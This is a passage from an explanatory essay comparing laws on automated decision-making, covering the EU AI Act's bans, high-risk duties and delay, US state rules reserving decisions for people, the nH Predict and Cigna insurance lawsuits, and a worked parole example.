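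In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission interprets this ban as protecting job applicants too, but only against software that uses biometric data, such as a face or a voice. An employer may therefore still have a language model score cover letters for warmth, though this would normally count as a high-risk use. California has a similar new ban. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, it covers AI surveillance tools that recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state, and the scope of its safety exception is uncertain. A warehouse might argue that the exception lets it monitor stress to prevent accidents.

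The AI Act also bans systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Profiling means using software to evaluate a person from personal data, such as his debts, address and car. The ban does not apply to software that helps people assess someone's involvement in a crime when objective, verifiable facts already link him to it. Police may use software to compare a burglary suspect's phone records with the times of the break-ins, but not to pick out likely burglars by their debts alone.

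The word "solely" limits this ban much as it limits Article 22 of the GDPR. A model that also uses past convictions probably falls outside the ban, because the Act separately lists predicting reoffending as a high-risk use when the prediction is not based solely on profiling. A developer could therefore make a weak model legal by adding a few verifiable facts that do not improve it much.

### What high-risk systems must meet

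The AI Act allows high-risk uses but attaches duties to them. These uses include hiring, marking exams, scoring credit, deciding on benefits, pricing health insurance, and many uses by police, prisons and courts.

Developers must use relevant and sufficiently representative training data, check the data for bias, and record what they assume the data measure. The developers of the American health care model would have had to write down that they were using cost to represent medical need, which might have prompted someone to object. Checking for bias often requires sensitive data, since developers can't tell whether software rejects deaf applicants more often unless they know which applicants are deaf. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that recent amendments widened the legal basis for using personal data to check for bias.

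Developers must also document the system, make it log its operation, and state its accuracy in the instructions. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't specify a number. For most of the listed uses, developers certify their own compliance without an outside inspection.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the developer to design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules address several reasons overseers fail, but warning people about automation bias has done little to reduce it in experiments. Article 14 does not expressly require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

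Public bodies, banks and some insurers must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they first use certain systems. Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22, it covers decisions in which an official was genuinely involved, as long as he decided on the basis of the system's output. For example, it would help a claimant whose caseworker thought about her file but relied heavily on a score.

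### The delay

None of the developers' duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the part of the Commission's package that dealt with the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems were due to start. It postponed those duties by 16 months and the duties for systems in regulated products by a year. It is less clear when people can use Article 86, because it is in a different chapter from the postponed duties but covers only high-risk systems.

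The best argument for the delay is that companies did not know exactly how to comply. The Act relies on technical standards to turn phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" into something a developer can test, and these standards were late. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, another law firm's summary, explains that the Commission originally proposed to start the duties once standards or other guidance were available, with final deadlines that would apply even if they were not. The adopted law has fixed dates instead, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the duties will then start even if the standards are not ready. A further aim was to reduce the regulatory burden, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

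However, employers and banks already use these systems, and people rejected in the meantime have to rely on data protection and discrimination law. The original Act also exempted most systems already on the market when the duties began, unless their developers later changed the design significantly. If the same exemption applies from the new date, the delay could permanently exempt a hiring tool launched in 2027, provided its design stays much the same. Public authorities have less leeway, because the 2024 text gave them until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

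### Decisions that only people may make

Some American states are more direct. A 2024 California law bars AI and other software tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do so, and must first consider the patient's own history and circumstances. The tool may not rely solely on data about groups.

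The law lets insurers approve requests automatically, which limits how much of doctors' time it requires. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests, its software approves 880, and a doctor spends ten minutes on each of the other 120. That takes 20 hours, compared with about 167 if a doctor had to review every request. The system New Zealand planned for accident claims divided the work the same way.

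Illinois law reserves more than the final decision in therapy for people. Since August 2025, therapists may use AI for administrative work and, with the client's consent in some cases, for tasks such as analysing records. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states, and a licensed professional must approve any treatment plan it produces. This protects people in crisis from a chatbot that sounds kind but misses a warning sign. It may also leave some people with nobody to talk to, since not everyone can find or afford a therapist. The law exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so whether the restriction applies depends partly on how a company describes its product.

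California's newest law of this kind covers employment. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* explains that from July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies *primarily* on one must have a person corroborate the decision, and must notify the employee in writing afterwards. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

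National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that uses an employee's timecards to identify her as chronically absent. A reviewer who opens her personnel file and finds that she was on protected leave has to reject the output. But the law allows him to corroborate the decision with either the data behind the output or other information. If he checks only the timecards, he will find the same absences. The law also doesn't define "primarily", so an employer might avoid both the review and the notice by listing a few other considerations.

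Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill the year before. It covered hiring and promotion as well as dismissal, and protected independent contractors, including many app drivers. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". The narrower law addresses much of this objection, but it would not help contractors if a company's software closed their accounts.

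A decision reserved for people can also become a formality. Patients of Cigna, an American health insurer, allege that a system called PxDx let its doctors reject claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is true, doctors signed the refusals without considering them. On 30 October 2026 the patients asked a court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026).

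### Who decided: the case of nH Predict

The lawsuit over nH Predict depends on whether people made the decisions. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, uses the tool for patients in Medicare Advantage plans. These are privately run plans within Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. After leaving hospital, patients may need weeks in a nursing facility. nH Predict compares them with similar past patients and estimates, among other things, how long they will stay there.

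Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. His estate and other patients sued. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) sets out their allegations, and UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's fullest answer.

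| What the patients allege | What UnitedHealth answers | What the court has found |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict refused cover in place of doctors | Only doctors refuse cover, and they do not rely on the tool | Nothing yet |
| Staff had to follow its criteria or risk dismissal | Staff use it to plan discharges and help set dates for reviews, and use their own clinical judgement | Nothing yet |
| The company knew the tool was inaccurate, because over 90% of refusals fell on appeal | The allegations are unfounded | Nothing yet |

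The 90% figure covers only refusals that patients appealed, although it is often described as the tool's error rate. The newsletter reports a further allegation that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If so, about two of every 1,000 refusals went to appeal, and their outcomes are almost no evidence about the other 998.

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), gives better figures. It examined requests for admission to nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of refusals, and insurers reversed 95% of those. Of every 1,000 refusals, people appealed 180 and won 171. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 17% of all refusals were wrong, and as many as 99% were wrong if the 820 that nobody appealed were also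 mistakes. But insurers may have reversed some refusals because they received new documents.

naviHealth refused 14% of the requests it handled, compared with 11% at insurers that did the work themselves, and insurers reversed 97% of its refusals on appeal. This is a serious finding about naviHealth, but it is not evidence about nH Predict. The inspector general's summary does not mention the tool, and the figures concern requests made before admission. UnitedHealth says its staff stopped using nH Predict for those in May 2023. The lawsuit also concerns decisions to end a stay that had already begun.

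Even if UnitedHealth's account is correct, the tool could affect who loses cover. A short predicted stay may lead staff to schedule reviews earlier or more often. Suppose doctors wrongly end cover in one review out of 20. If the mistakes are independent, a patient with one review has a 5% chance of wrongly losing cover, and a patient with four has about a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴). A law that only reserved refusals for doctors would not prevent this, because doctors would already be making every refusal.

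The Medicare Act overrides most state law on these plans, so Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth in February 2025. California's rule on refusals probably does not apply to these plans for the same reason. Two claims survived because UnitedHealth had promised in its insurance documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make the decisions. At that stage the judge had to assume that the allegations were true. Federal guidance from 2024 allows a plan to use software to predict the length of a stay, but not to end cover on the prediction alone.

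The court therefore has to establish who made the decisions, not how well the tool predicts. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its makers designed it to replace doctors' judgement, and how the company's AI Review Board supervised it (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). UnitedHealth may withhold the source code, data and rules, which the judge did not consider relevant to the contract claims. The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusals of post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the tool in 2019. The timing suggests that the tool contributed, but UnitedHealth adopted naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time, and these may also explain the increase.

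The patients want compensation partly for the premiums they paid. Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) argues that customers would have paid less if they had known that software would replace the promised review. On this theory, a customer lost something of value even if a doctor would have reached the same result. The case will not be ready for trial before December 2027, more than five years after Lokken's accident.

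### Reasons, approval and impact assessments

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation have long required American lenders to give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons, or to tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. The reasons must be ones the lender actually used, so it cannot excuse itself by saying that its model is too complex to explain.

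However, the lender does not have to explain how each factor counted against an applicant. The woman with a stranger's missed payment on her file might read only "delinquent past or present credit obligations", a phrase from the official sample form. This might not surprise her, since she had missed one payment herself. But if the lender used a credit report, another federal law entitles her to a free copy, in which she could find the stranger's missed payment.

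US law on medical software differs in that opacity leads to more testing. Under a 2016 law, software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. A program that recommends an antibiotic and shows the guideline and test results behind its advice may qualify, but software that analyses scans does not, however clearly it shows the basis for its results.

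Hospitals can use black-box systems, but the developer may first have to give the FDA evidence that the system is safe and effective. This requirement is consistent with the argument that accuracy matters more than explanation when reading scans, since someone other than the doctor checks the accuracy. This check is often less demanding than a clinical trial, because many developers need only show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Even doctors who can review the basis for a system's recommendation may not have time to do so.

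Before a Canadian federal department uses software to make or support administrative decisions, it must answer roughly a hundred questions about the software's purpose, data and likely effects on people. The answers determine the software's impact level, from I to IV, and the department publishes the results. At levels I and II, the software may make the decision alone. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision, and the department must meet stricter requirements for explanation and review.

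The department fills in the questionnaire itself. Good answers about safeguards can lower a system's risk score enough to move it from level III to level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. This rewards departments for adding protections, but it also gives them a reason to overstate those protections. Publishing the assessment helps only if outsiders read it and know enough to challenge it.

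Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI would have required private companies to carry out such assessments every year and to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, reports criticism of the law's broad scope, its burden on businesses and uncertainty about how to comply. The state repealed the law in May 2026, before it took effect.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) describes the new law, which applies when software materially influences an important decision about a consumer. Companies will have to notify people beforehand and explain an adverse result within 30 days, and people will be able to seek human review. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act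 With New Framework*. Neither the original act nor its replacement was in force in December 2026.

The new Colorado law will be better at revealing a mistake in one person's file than a pattern across thousands. A yearly assessment might have shown that hiring software was rejecting too many deaf applicants, but under the new law each applicant will get a letter about her own case.

### What the rules cost

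Complying with rules like these costs money, and the burden is greatest for small developers because much of the cost is the same regardless of how many customers they have. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying with the AI Act would cost €6,000–7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification, or about 5–9% of the price in total. The Commission made these forecasts before the final text existed, and the delay suggests that compliance has proved harder than it expected. Customers also have to pay for human oversight.

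The rules may do more harm by delaying good systems or keeping them out of use altogether. Suppose a new system for reading scans would find 40 more of every 1,000 cancers than doctors find now. In a country with 10,000 cases a year, each year of delay means 400 more people miss an early diagnosis. Nobody can identify these people, so regulators rarely get the blame. Most of the rules also apply to software but not to the unaided human judgement it would replace. If the bail simulations from New York are roughly right, a rule that kept a good algorithm out of court would keep people in jail without making anyone safer.

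This is a good argument against slow approval and against treating every tool alike, but a weaker one against testing. The hospitals that adopted Epic's sepsis model without an independent test paid for the system and for the staff time spent on false alarms. Testing it first would have cost much less.

Critics also worry that organisations will comply only on paper. A developer can write a thorough risk assessment for a bad model, and an insurer can employ doctors who approve whatever they see. Green's objection to human oversight policies applies here, since a certificate may make it easier for an agency to buy a tool it should have rejected. Rules that outsiders can check, such as a requirement to publish the error rate from an independent test, are the least open to this problem, but they are also among the more expensive.

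### One parole system under different rules

Suppose a state buys a black-box system that ranks its 500 parole applicants each year from lowest to highest predicted risk, and the parole board hears only the first 200. The system was trained on re-arrests and past convictions, and it also scores remorse from a video interview. One applicant ranks 260th because his file wrongly lists an assault committed by another man. Without that error, he would have ranked 150th and had a hearing.

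| Type of rule | What it would probably catch | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bans like the EU's | Little, unless the state dropped convictions and used profiling alone | The remorse score, because a parole interview is neither work nor education |
| Duties like those for high-risk systems in the EU | The use of re-arrests to represent crimes, and bias in the training data | The assault in one man's file |
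| A decision reserved for the board | A refusal of parole by the software | The lack of a hearing, unless the rule also covers delay |
| Reasons, as in US credit law | The assault, if the notice lists it | The weak evidence behind the remorse score |
| Approval before use, as for medical devices | The remorse score, if the state had no evidence for it | The assault |
| An impact assessment like Canada's | The high stakes, which would require a person to make the final decision | Problems that the department leaves out of its answers |

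The wording of a reserved decision matters here. The state could claim that its software refused nobody and only arranged the parole board's calendar, although 300 people will not get a hearing that year. That claim might succeed under a rule modelled on California's employment law, which covers decisions to discipline or dismiss. California's health insurance law also forbids software to *delay* care, and a parole rule with the same wording would probably cover the 300 people.

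The applicant in 260th place needs a notice of reasons that mentions the assault, and someone with the authority to correct his file and move him up the list. If he has convictions of his own, a general notice citing his "criminal history" would not be enough to alert him to the error. The EU's duties might have led the developer to build a better model, but it would still have counted the assault against him.

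None of these rules determines how many hearings the board should hold. If it heard 300 people instead of 200, he would get a hearing even with the assault on his file, and a board member might ask him about it.
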